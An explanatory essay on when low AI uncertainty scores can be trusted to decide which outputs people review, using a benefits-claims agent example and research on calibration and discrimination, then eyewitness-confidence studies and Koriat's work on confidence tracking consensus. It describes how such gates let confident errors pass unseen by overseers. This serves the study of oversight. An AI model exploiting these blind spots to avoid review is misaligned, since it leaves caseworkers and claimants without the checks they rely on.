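# When low model uncertainty can and cannot be trusted as a signal for oversight

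## What is an uncertainty gate, and what does it leave unreviewed?

An uncertainty gate is a rule that decides which outputs of an AI system a person will check, based on how uncertain the system is about each one. Outputs with an uncertainty score above a set threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest go ahead unchecked. Engineers and researchers also call this escalation, deferral or selective classification. The practice has spread because large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) now produce far more than staff can read. Reviewers read only a fraction of the outputs, so the gate's safety depends on the quality of the unchecked ones.

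Benefit claims give a concrete case. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud business, sketches an agent (an LLM that can call software tools and take actions) for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The guide is a vendor's illustration and reports no results from a live office, but the mechanism in it is typical. The agent gathers the evidence, works out eligibility and drafts a decision, and a confidence score accompanies the draft. If the case is a routine renewal with no change in income, and the score is at least 0.92, the agent approves it. Otherwise a caseworker decides. (Confidence is uncertainty turned round, so a confidence of at least 0.92 is an uncertainty of at most 0.08.)

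A second rule in the same design blocks automatic approval whenever the case file shows a change in income, however high the score. But if a claimant's new job is missing from the file, the rule doesn't apply. The score may well be high, in which case the renewal is approved automatically. The guide doesn't specify how to compute the score, although the method matters a good deal.

### Four outcomes

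Suppose the office handles 1,000 renewals, the agent gets 50 of them wrong, and the gate sends 200 to caseworkers. The numbers are invented, but every gate divides its outputs in this way:

| | Agent's decision is right | Agent's decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 785: time saved | 15: confident errors, which nobody sees |
| Reviewed | 165: needless reviews | 35: errors a caseworker can correct |

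*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of these outcomes for content moderation, where an LLM judges whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. Every review takes a moderator's time, and the paper estimates the cost of a missed error from the customers a platform loses. In that setting, one review cost about 0.64 times as much as one missed error. Few people would accept that ratio for decisions about food benefits. According to AWS, states face financial sanctions when SNAP error rates exceed 6%, and its design sends denials to a caseworker whatever the score.

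The two kinds of failure also differ in what the office learns from them. A needless review leaves a record: the caseworker confirms the draft, and a manager can count the confirmations and loosen the threshold. A confident error leaves nothing. The caseworkers in the example find 35 errors among 200 cases, and nothing in their work hints at the other 15, which surface only if a claimant complains or someone checks a random audit sample of the released renewals. (The table is also generous to the reviewed side. Caseworkers who see a wrong draft do not always correct it.)

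*Pinocchio* (2026) proposes a fast way to estimate a model's uncertainty from outside the model, and one of its worked examples uses real outputs from a tool that answers quantitative questions for investment analysts. The uncertainty score sorts answers into three tiers. The green tier, which goes out directly, held 30% of the outputs, and 95.3% of those were right. The yellow tier held 11%, with 72.9% right, and the red tier held 59%, with only 12.1% right. The score sorted the answers well, on a task where the model was wrong more often than not. But 27 of the 571 green answers were wrong, and an analyst who received one of them would have had the same assurance as for the 544 correct ones. Analysts would also have had to check the 70% of outputs in the yellow and red tiers.

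### Calibration and discrimination

The meaning of a low uncertainty score depends on two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy. Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever scale the score uses.

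A confidence score can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but the score is useless to a gate because any threshold sends either all the answers to review or none. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also describes the opposite case. In the SNAP office, for example, every right decision might score 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. Discrimination is perfect, and a threshold of 0.97 would catch every error. But the scores for the wrong decisions are far too high, and an office that read them as the actual probability of being right and set its threshold at 0.92 would release every wrong decision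 without review.

For a gate, discrimination matters more than calibration. Staff can compensate for poor calibration by moving the threshold, once they have checked enough cases to see where the errors lie. But no threshold can separate correct answers from incorrect ones with the same score.

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three right answers have uncertainties of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30, and two wrong answers have 0.10 and 0.60, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.60 is more uncertain than all three right answers, and the one at 0.10 is more uncertain than one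 of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on multiple-choice questions.

The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a gate uses only one, so two uncertainty measures with the same AUROC can leave different numbers of errors among the unreviewed outputs. If the right answers above had instead scored 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, and the wrong ones 0.30 and 0.40, the AUROC would still be four out of six. But a gate that reviews everything above 0.25 would release no errors, whereas it released one with the first set of scores.

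At typical AUROC values, an uncertainty gate sends many correct answers to review. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published figures for LLMs and simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in that literature. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range the paper considers, it still had to withhold about 28%. In an office with a gate, staff would review those correct answers unnecessarily.

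Signals with similar calibration errors can also differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, so calibration error alone can make them look interchangeable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, the consensus among its answers, and a reading of its internal state. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, too close to tell apart. Yet consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution, which is related to discrimination, measures how much accuracy differs between answers that received different scores. The pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each signal, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the overall pattern.

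Stated confidence did even worse in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), where 13 models, most of them small, judged whether answers were right and said how sure they were. Across 17,420 judgements, average confidence was only 0.005 higher when the judgement was correct than when it was wrong. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was higher for the wrong judgements. On the subset with the most reliable answer key, 38% of the judgements made with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong. A threshold of 0.92 on a score like that would offer very little protection.

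### Who can compute which score

Stated confidence requires only a prompt, but the three most closely studied alternatives require more. Token entropy uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, or word-piece, as it writes. Semantic entropy groups several answers to the same question by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute in producing an answer. Bachar and colleagues use the usual labels for these levels of access: black-box for methods that use only the answers, grey-box for those that also use token probabilities, and white-box for those that use the model's internals.

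Customers of the big commercial models have been losing the middle level, access to token probabilities (in practice their logarithms, or "logprobs"). Under the rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can obtain logprobs only with a model's reasoning switched off. This is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which cannot run without reasoning. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* promoted logprobs as a way to see how its Gemini models reach their outputs, useful for instance for judging whether a retrieved document supports an answer. A developer, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's forum why they had vanished, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. The reply was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents a layer that lets software written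 for OpenAI's models call Claude, and lists the logprobs field there as always empty.

Anyone who can pay for repeated sampling can still use it. Anthropic's layer returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. That is tolerable for a single question but much less so for an agent that takes dozens of steps, because each step would need its own samples. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) consider the cost prohibitive in long tasks. They rate token probabilities as free wherever a provider exposes them, and stated confidence as nearly free but without theoretical grounding.

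Anyone can download an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can read its token probabilities, sample it as often as they like and train probes on its activations. Renting such a model from a host brings back some restrictions. Microsoft documents a logprobs option, with up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, in an interface that also serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, but this option does not expose activations. For a closed model, only the developer can build a probe. A state agency that buys its claims agent from a commercial provider must therefore rely mostly on repeated sampling and stated confidence, and it cannot reproduce a result that depends on activations.

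An overseer can also combine the available signals. Bachar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on token probabilities, stated confidence and the LLM's own reports that a case was inconclusive, using moderation decisions they knew to be right or wrong. With GPT-4o mini on English texts, the AUROC rose from about 0.84 for the best single signal to 0.93 for the combination. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on videos in twelve languages, it fell from 0.75 to 0.68, so an office also has to test a combined score on its own cases.

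### Uncertain about what?

At least three kinds of doubt can raise an agent's uncertainty score, though so far we have treated the score as measuring only doubt about whether an output is right. The agent may be unsure of a fact, such as whether a claimant's income has changed. It may be unsure what the person wants, since someone who writes "I've moved, what happens to my benefits?" could be reporting a new address or asking about eligibility. Or it may be unsure what to do next, such as whether to consult the wage database or ask for a payslip first.

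Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric (irreducible, from ambiguity or chance) and epistemic (from lack of knowledge). Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular definitions contradict one another and lose their meaning once a model converses with a user. They propose a separate category for uncertainty that arises because the user left something out. Later papers also use the two terms inconsistently, so it is safer to describe the source of uncertainty in plain words. Bachar and colleagues label missing evidence aleatoric and gaps in the written policy epistemic, while *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) labels missing evidence about the world epistemic and an unclear user goal aleatoric.

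The last paper's practical point holds even though the labels are confused, because each kind of doubt has its own remedy. If different readings of the user's goal lead to different actions, the agent should ask the user. If the goal is clear but the right action isn't, the agent should look up the facts. A gate that sends both kinds of doubt to a caseworker wastes the caseworker's time on questions that the claimant or a database could have answered.

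An agent doesn't always need to resolve its uncertainty before acting. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that when one acceptable action suits every admissible reading of a request, the agent should take it. The models they tested could often recognise when a request needed clarification, but they also intervened when an action was already justified. Oh and colleagues describe a similar problem with measuring uncertainty. If the database and the payslip are equally good first steps, the model's probabilities will spread over both, and its score will look the same as if it didn't know what to do. They tested token-based scores and stated confidence on simulated customer service in retail and telecoms, using GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Kimi-K2.5. The AUROCs for predicting a failed task ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and several were close to chance.

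An uncertainty gate can leave wrong outputs unreviewed. An agent can be quite sure what the claimant wants and which button to press, but be wrong about the claimant's income. An uncertainty score averaged over the whole exchange may still be low because most of the exchange was easy.

Courts have faced a similar problem for much longer. When a witness identifies a suspect, the jury cannot inspect the witness's memory, so it has to decide how far to rely on the witness's confidence instead. Psychologists have studied when that confidence is reliable by staging crimes in which they know who the culprit is.

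## When does a confident eyewitness turn out to be right?

*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reviewed experiments with staged crimes and found that witnesses who were highly confident when they first picked out a suspect were right about 97% of the time. But mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to over 70% of the 349 wrongful convictions that DNA tests overturned in the United States between 1989 and 2016, and by the time of the trial those witnesses were nearly always certain. Several state courts have since told juries to put little faith in how sure a witness sounds.

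Both findings can be true because they concern confidence at different times. The juries heard witnesses express confidence in court, often long after the crime and after many conversations with the police. Wixted and Wells looked at the confidence witnesses expressed within minutes of their first identification, in lineups that gave them no hint about whom to pick.

In a lineup, the police show a witness a suspect, who may be guilty or innocent, among several "fillers", people of similar appearance whom the police know to be innocent. Most lineups today consist of photographs. Wixted and Wells call a lineup pristine if it meets five conditions, which a group of psychologists had recommended in 1998:

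| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The lineup has only one suspect, with at least five fillers | Guesses that always count. If everyone is a suspect, a witness who picks at random is sure to incriminate somebody. |
| The suspect does not stand out | Choice by description. If only the suspect has the moustache the witness mentioned, a person who never saw the crime could pick him. |
| The witness hears that the culprit may not be there | Pressure to choose. Witnesses often come to find the culprit, and may think that choosing nobody is a failure. |
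| The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is | Hints before the choice and praise after it, most of them unintended. |
| The witness states a level of confidence at once | Later inflation, from the police, other witnesses or preparation for trial. |

These conditions work by keeping out other sources of confidence, not by improving the witness's memory. The witness's confidence then depends mainly on how well a face matches that memory. In a fair lineup, the culprit's face is usually the only strong match, because it is the face that created the memory. But low confidence is a warning under any conditions. Wixted and Wells advise treating a hesitant first identification as error-prone no matter how well the police ran the lineup.

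### Accuracy at each level of confidence

The courts that dismissed confidence were relying on published research. In 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court told trial judges to stop inviting jurors to consider a witness's certainty, citing a "lack of correlation" between certainty and accuracy. New Jersey's 2012 jury instructions call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Early studies had found correlations between 0 and 0.2. In 1995 a review by Sporer and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.41, for witnesses who chose someone from the lineup, but later papers often cited even that review as evidence of a weak link.

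The correlation between confidence and accuracy is a poor guide to whether a confident witness is right, as Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996. Suppose 100 witnesses say they are 60% sure and 60 of them are right, while another 100 say they are 80% sure and 80 are right. Both groups are perfectly calibrated, but the correlation is only 0.22. If the groups were 10% and 90% sure, and just as well calibrated, it would be 0.8. The correlation depends on how widely confidence varies, so a low value may mean only that most witnesses felt about equally sure. This matters for a gate, because scores that are close together sort answers poorly. But a jury assessing one witness needs to know how often witnesses with that level of confidence are right.

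Confidence-accuracy characteristic analysis, which the psychologist Laura Mickes introduced in 2015, measures what a jury wants to know, which is how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right when they identify a suspect. For each level of confidence, researchers divide the number of witnesses who chose the culprit by the number who chose any suspect, guilty or innocent. They leave out witnesses who chose a filler, because the police already know that those witnesses are wrong. Many experiments have no designated innocent suspect, so researchers estimate how often one would have been chosen by dividing the total number of choices from lineups without the culprit by the number of faces in a lineup.

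Wixted and Wells applied this method to three of the experiments behind the 1995 review, the only ones whose data they could still obtain. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.37, but accuracy rose from 61% at the lowest level of confidence to 97% at the highest. In 15 later studies with a 100-point scale, it rose from 64% to 97%. Accuracy at high confidence was between 94% and nearly 100% in every study, while accuracy at low confidence ranged from 38% to 83%.

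Using confidence to judge accuracy works only for witnesses who choose someone from the lineup. When witnesses reject the whole lineup, their confidence is a much weaker guide to whether the culprit was absent.

### A laboratory study and the Houston police

*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) is the most direct test so far. It reanalysed an online experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells in which 6,230 people watched a mock crime from one of five simulated distances and then saw a six-person lineup. It compared the results with 348 lineups that the Houston Police Department ran in robbery cases in 2013. Suspect identifications made with high confidence were about 97% accurate in both.

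The counts from the laboratory study show what that percentage includes:

| Stated confidence | Chose the culprit | Chose an innocent suspect (estimated) | Chose a filler | Right, among suspects chosen | Right, among all faces chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 590 | 119 | 967 | 83% | 35% |
| 70–80 | 556 | 46 | 384 | 92% | 56% |
| 90–100 | 933 | 23 | 192 | 98% | 81% |

(The 98% becomes 97% after an adjustment, because slightly more than half the lineups contained the culprit.)

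Confidence predicts accuracy in both of the last two columns, but the accuracy levels are very different. The most confident witnesses made 215 errors, and 192 of those were identifications of fillers, which the police would have recognised as errors immediately. A wrong decision about a food-benefit renewal can't be recognised that way, so the 81%, which counts filler identifications as errors, is the better comparison for an AI system's confidence. The 97% excludes them and so depends on the lineup as well as the witness.

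Nobody knows which Houston suspects were guilty, so the police figure is an estimate. Wixted and Wells give a rough version of the calculation. Highly confident witnesses chose the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. In a fair lineup, witnesses should choose an innocent suspect about as often as any single filler. With five fillers per lineup, the 17 filler choices imply that about three of the 72 suspect choices were of innocent people, so about 69, or 96%, were correct.

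The more formal estimate comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each face produces a memory signal of some strength. The culprit's face produces a stronger signal on average than an innocent person's, but the two ranges overlap. The witness chooses the face with the strongest signal if that signal passes a threshold. Two higher thresholds separate low from medium confidence and medium from high. Researchers can fit this model to the Houston choices to estimate both the accuracy at each confidence level and the share of lineups that contained the culprit. They estimated that share at only 35%. The model gives the 97% figure if half the lineups contain the culprit, as in most experiments.

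Wixted and Mickes checked the method by running the model without data on which of the laboratory lineups contained the culprit. For lineups showing all the faces together, the model estimated that 45% contained the culprit, and the true share was 50%. For lineups showing one face at a time, the estimate was 60% and the true share was 61%. When they mixed the data so that 35% of lineups contained the culprit, the estimates were 32% and 37%, respectively.

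A confident identification is less likely to be right when fewer of the suspects placed in lineups are guilty. If confident identifications are 97% accurate when half the suspects are guilty, and witnesses' response rates to guilty and to innocent suspects stay the same, Bayes' rule gives an accuracy of about 95% when 35% are guilty and 78% when 10% are. In a national survey that Wixted and Wells cite, more than a third of US crime investigators thought they needed no evidence before putting someone in a lineup. So when police act on hunches, more of the confident identifications they get will be wrong, even if the witnesses are equally good.

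Critics have questioned whether the Houston lineups were fair. If innocent suspects tended to stand out, dividing the filler choices by five would underestimate how often witnesses chose an innocent suspect. People who had read only the witness's description picked out the suspect no more often than chance, but that test covered just 30 of the lineups. Wixted and Mickes then refitted the model to allow innocent suspects to stand out, and found no sign that they did. That result still depends on the model being roughly right. The laboratory figure is firmer because the researchers knew who was guilty.

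An accuracy figure applies only to the set of cases in which it was measured, so confident identifications can also have a low error rate at the lineup but a high one among cases that reach trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 confident identifications, of which 2%, or 200, are mistaken. In their example, all 200 innocent people insist on a trial, while 97% of the 9,800 guilty people plead guilty, leaving 294 to be tried. Of the 494 defendants at trial, 40% are therefore innocent. These numbers are hypothetical, and with milder assumptions accuracy at trial stays at 96%.

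### Witnesses who had a poor view

Real witnesses often see the culprit briefly, from far away or in the dark. Psychologists agree that this makes them less accurate overall. They disagree about whether it makes the *confident* ones less accurate, and the answer matters to anyone who relies on a witness's confidence because they don't know how good the view was.

In the studies that Wixted and Wells reviewed, witnesses who waited months before seeing the lineup, saw a weapon or had to identify someone of another race made more mistakes, but accuracy at high confidence usually changed little. Distance has had a larger effect. In Ayala's study, confident identifications were still 89% accurate at 210 feet (64 metres), but in a 2020 experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues with 3,762 participants, accuracy fell from about 97% at 3 metres to 63% at 20 metres. *Simulated viewing distance impairs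 the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Davis and Peterson, 2022) also found that long distances weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, while moderate distances did not.

But few witnesses were confident in the worst conditions. In Ayala's study, a third of the participants confidently identified a suspect at 10 feet, but fewer than 3% (33 people) did at 210 feet. In Lockamyeir's experiment, Wixted and Mickes estimate from the published figures that 19 out of 1,194 did at 20 metres. With so few people, a handful who weren't paying attention could lower the accuracy a lot, and Wixted and Mickes think the 63% figure is too unreliable to guide courts.

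Likelihood-ratio theory is one explanation for why a poor view makes confident identifications rare but leaves the few that remain reliable. According to the theory, witnesses have some sense of how good their view was, and when it was poor they demand a stronger match before they call themselves certain.

A simplified case with one face shows how much stronger the match must be. Let the signals from innocent faces have an average of 0 and those from the culprit an average of *d′* ("d-prime", the standard measure of how well memory tells the two apart), both with a standard deviation of 1. A signal of strength *x* is then exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2) times as likely to come from the culprit as from an innocent person. Suppose a witness wants this ratio to be at least 20 before claiming high confidence. Solving for *x* gives a criterion of about 3/*d′* + *d′*/2:

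- With a good memory (*d′* = 2), the criterion is 2.5, and 31% of culprits produce a signal that strong.
- With a weaker one (*d′* = 1), it is 3.5, and only 0.6% of culprits do.
- With a very weak one (*d′* = 0.5), it is above 6, and practically no face will ever reach it.

Real witnesses shift their criteria in this direction. When Wixted and Mickes fitted their model separately to each distance in Ayala's study, the criterion for high confidence rose as memory got worse. The criterion for choosing anyone at all fell, which the theory also predicts. So witnesses with a poor view were more willing to choose someone on weak evidence, but they needed stronger evidence to say they were certain.

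The adjustment is incomplete, though. In Lockamyeir's experiment *d′* was only 0.29 at 20 metres, and a witness who followed the rule above would have needed a signal more than ten standard deviations above the average innocent face. Nobody should have been confident, yet some people were, and the figure of 19 understates how many. An accuracy of 63% means that about 12 of the 19 identifications were correct and an estimated seven were of innocent suspects. That estimate comes from about 42 people who confidently chose a face from a lineup without the culprit, a number researchers divide by six. Confident wrong choices therefore outnumbered confident right ones by more than three to one. The accuracy figure was still 63% because five-sixths of the wrong choices were counted as fillers and left out.

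The same distinction is behind a dispute about the Houston data. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi divided the cases by how good the witness's view had been. After a good view, 87% of confident choices were of the suspect, compared with only 71% after a poor one. They concluded that poor conditions make even confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes replied with two groups from Ayala's study that had nearly the same percentages, 88% and 73%. The researchers in that study knew who was guilty, so they could tell that confident identifications of a suspect were 98% and 96% accurate. This is a good answer for a court, because fillers are never prosecuted. But an overseer has no fillers to expose errors, so Giacona and colleagues' measure is more relevant to oversight, and it fell substantially when the view was poor.

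### Children and missing records

Likelihood-ratio theory assumes that people can tell when their memory is weak. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 1,055 participants, most of them children at museums. In a virtual-reality headset, each participant watched two men steal a woman's bags in a park. The thieves' faces were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Participants then saw two lineups, one with a thief and one without, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale illustrated with emojis.

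Memory was poor in every group, with *d′* between 0.14 and 0.66, and the longer view made no significant difference. When children chose a suspect with the highest confidence, they were right only about 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. Those aged 9 to 13 did better, at about 70%, but that figure is based on six correct identifications. Moore and colleagues conclude that high confidence did not indicate high accuracy, even with a pristine lineup.

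The adults' results are harder to interpret. Adults gave the highest confidence rating in only 15 of 426 lineups, so the researchers could not calculate an accuracy for it. They chose a face in eight of those 15 lineups, and all eight faces were fillers. Eight choices are too few to support a conclusion, but likelihood-ratio theory does predict that people with such weak memories will rarely be confident. The youngest children, aged 5 to 8, had the weakest memories but gave the highest rating about a third of the time. In an earlier study, confident children in that age range were around 90% accurate when they had a good view. Their confidence was therefore informative until the task became hard, when it did not fall far enough.

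This suggests that good procedure is not enough, and that the witness also has to notice when their memory is weak. Moore and colleagues add a practical objection that applies to adults too. Nobody measures *d′* in a real case, so a court cannot know whether the witness's memory was strong enough for their confidence to indicate accuracy. According to likelihood-ratio theory, the witness's own caution makes the measurement unnecessary, but the theory doesn't specify how weak a memory can get before that caution fails.

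*Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) disputes the claim that the witnesses in the DNA exonerations were unsure at first and became certain later. Defenders of confidence had used this claim to argue that the witnesses' initial confidence would have given the right warning. They cited the work of Brandon Garrett, a legal scholar who had studied the trial records of 161 such cases. In 34 cases (21%), witnesses testified that they had been uncertain at first. In 64, witnesses had originally chosen a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 they said that they had never seen the culprit's face. Allowing for overlap, 91 cases had at least one of these problems. The records of the other 70 have no information on these points, and only four of the 161 cases had a full recording of the identification.

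Berkowitz and colleagues are right that the police rarely recorded how confident a witness was at the first identification. Wixted and Mickes point out that confident errors at that stage are hard to find among the exonerations, but with so few records they would be hard to find even if they were common. The experiments that support the figure of 97% don't depend on these records.

Berkowitz and colleagues argue that confidence is a weaker sign of accuracy in some witnesses. In one study they cite, people who are bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. They make the same argument about witnesses over 40, but the evidence on age is mixed. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports that confident identifications were highly accurate in both age groups. Berkowitz and colleagues also accuse researchers of letting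 confidence override all other evidence. Wixted and Mickes say this misreads their work, and they recommend weighing confidence along with other evidence, such as how quickly the witness decided and how they explained the choice.

### How confidence gets contaminated

The two camps agree that confidence is easy to corrupt. The corruption can happen before, during or after the lineup, and in each case something other than the witness's memory of the culprit makes a face seem right.

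Unfair lineups are the best-documented cause of confident errors. Colloff, Wade and Strange showed people a video of a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. Accuracy at high confidence was about 66% if only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, compared with 86% if everyone had it or the researchers concealed it. Even 86% is below the usual level for fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why. In an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, an unfair lineup reduced accuracy at the highest confidence from 100% to 80%. Fillers who look nothing like the culprit also make witnesses surer of a wrong choice, because the suspect seems a better match by comparison.

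Resemblance can have the same effect even when everyone has acted in good faith. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted slightly altered the hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape in a culprit's photograph and used the result as the innocent suspect. Confident identifications were then only about 70% accurate. Such a close likeness rarely occurs by chance, but a police search can produce one. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. The police had found McAlister through a composite sketch made with the victim's help, so their search had selected for resemblance. The remedy is to choose fillers who also look like the sketch. Otherwise the witness can sincerely and confidently identify an innocent man.

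Suggestion can begin before the lineup. In a study by Quinlivan and colleagues, leading witnesses to expect the culprit in the lineup largely cancelled the effect of a later warning that he might be absent. These witnesses made more mistaken identifications and were more confident in them. Berkowitz and colleagues give the example of a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and then sees an arrested man's photograph in a newspaper. The clerk has in effect already made an identification before the official lineup, and no police procedure can restore the original memory.

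An officer who knows who the suspect is can also influence the witness unintentionally. Garrioch and Brimacombe told some lineup administrators that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was not in the lineup. All the administrators had instructions to follow a script. Witnesses who chose the expected person became much more confident than those whose administrator had no expectation. Afterwards, all the administrators believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none. Asking the people involved is therefore a poor way to find out whether an administrator influenced a witness's confidence.

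Open feedback has an even larger effect. A remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises witnesses' confidence in a mistaken identification by about one standard deviation, according to a meta-analysis by Steblay, Wells and Douglass that Wixted and Wells cite. Suppose that confidence among mistaken witnesses follows a bell curve and that 7% of them would call themselves highly confident without feedback. A shift of one standard deviation raises that share to 32%. Accurate witnesses gain less confidence from the same remark, so feedback also makes confidence less useful for telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

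In these experiments, feedback also raises how confident witnesses remember being when they made their choice, before anyone had commented on it. They also report having had a better view and having paid closer attention. The effect is as large in witnesses who deny that the remark affected them as in those who admit it. If no one recorded a witness's confidence at the time, a court cannot recover it by asking later.

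The case of Ronald Cotton illustrates all of this. Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped, looked at a set of police photographs for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." Every man in the set was a suspect, so she could not mistakenly choose a filler. The police told her she had done well, and later showed her a live lineup in which Cotton was the only suspect. The real rapist, Bobby Poole, was in neither the photographs nor the lineup. At the trial in 1985, Thompson identified Cotton with complete confidence, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 she wrote of the first identification: "I was completely confident. I was sure." Her hesitation over the photographs had been a good warning, but the jury relied on her certainty at trial.

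Confidence can still be informative when the pristine conditions aren't met. In a showup, the police present a single suspect with no fillers, which violates the first condition. Confident identifications from showups are still about 80% accurate, according to Wixted and Mickes. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* examined real cases from two US police agencies and found that more confident identifications tended to go with stronger independent evidence of guilt. But the top level of confidence was no better a sign of guilt than the level below it ("probably the person"), so accepting only the top level would have discarded useful identifications without making the rest more reliable.

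Contamination also leaves the original choice unchanged, so it is hard to detect from the choice alone. In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (Bell, Menne and Buchner, 2026), 1,565 people received positive or negative feedback after each lineup, regardless of whether they were right. The feedback altered their confidence but not their estimated ability to detect the culprit, as expected, since it came after the choice. The positive feedback praised participants and told them that most other people had given the same answer, without claiming that the answer was correct. Such agreement can raise confidence whether or not the majority is right.

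## Does human confidence track correctness or agreement?

An answer's popularity can raise people's confidence in it even when nobody tells them how others answered. Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, argues that people can't check directly whether they are right, so they infer it from cues such as how quickly an answer came to mind and how consistently their thoughts supported it. Those cues follow an answer's popularity more closely than its correctness.

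The rival view, called direct access, is that people can sense what is in their memory. In 1965 Hart proposed an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory before the person retrieves it. Several findings fit poorly with this view. People who studied pairs of words predicted about the same recall whether they expected the test immediately, in a week or in a year. People who had to list four reasons for an answer were less confident in it than people who had to list one, presumably because the later reasons were hard to find. When Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers before a quiz, those answers came to mind faster and people trusted them more.

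Koriat's own doubts began with a 1975 study in which he gave people pairs of opposites from languages they had never heard, such as *tuun* and *luk*, and asked which word meant "deep" and which "shallow". They were right 58% of the time, slightly better than chance. Their accuracy rose from 54% for answers they called wild guesses to 66% for those they thought reasonably likely to be right. They could not have remembered the words' meanings, so Koriat suspected that people were more confident in the match that most people choose, and that this match was usually correct. A year later he added many pairs for which most people choose the wrong match, and on those pairs people were more confident when they were wrong.

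### The experiment with 105 questions

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One’s Answers*, repeated the test with general knowledge, where people do have something to remember. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 two-choice questions, including some deliberately chosen because they tend to mislead people, and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Koriat then sorted the questions by how the students had answered, counting a majority only if at least 28 of the 41 agreed, more than chance would readily produce.

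| | Majority right | No clear majority | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 57 | 13 |
| Average confidence | 77.8% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Confidence and accuracy (gamma) | .47 | .04 | −.24 |
| Decision time and accuracy (gamma) | −.26 | .01 | .20 |

Gamma is a rank correlation. To calculate it, researchers pair each of a student's right answers with each of the wrong ones, ignore ties, and subtract the share of pairs in which the wrong answer had the higher confidence from the share in which the right one did. A gamma of .47 means that the right answer had the higher confidence in about 74% of the pairs, and a gamma of −.24 means that the wrong answer did in 62% of them. Gamma over all 105 questions was .24, which does not show the reversal.

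The reversal appeared in most of the students. On the misleading questions, 29 of the 39 who gave both right and wrong answers were more confident when they were wrong. The pattern was the same in the more knowledgeable half of the group as in the other half.

Like confidence, speed tracked the majority answer, and students gave that answer faster whether it was right or wrong. Yet they were more confident in their faster answers on all three sets of questions. They seem to have treated speed as a sign of correctness throughout, even where it misled them.

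After a short break, the students answered all the questions again and made the same choice 83% of the time. Their original confidence had averaged 72.5% for the answers they repeated and 56.4% for those they changed. On the misleading questions, they were more likely to repeat a wrong answer than a correct one.

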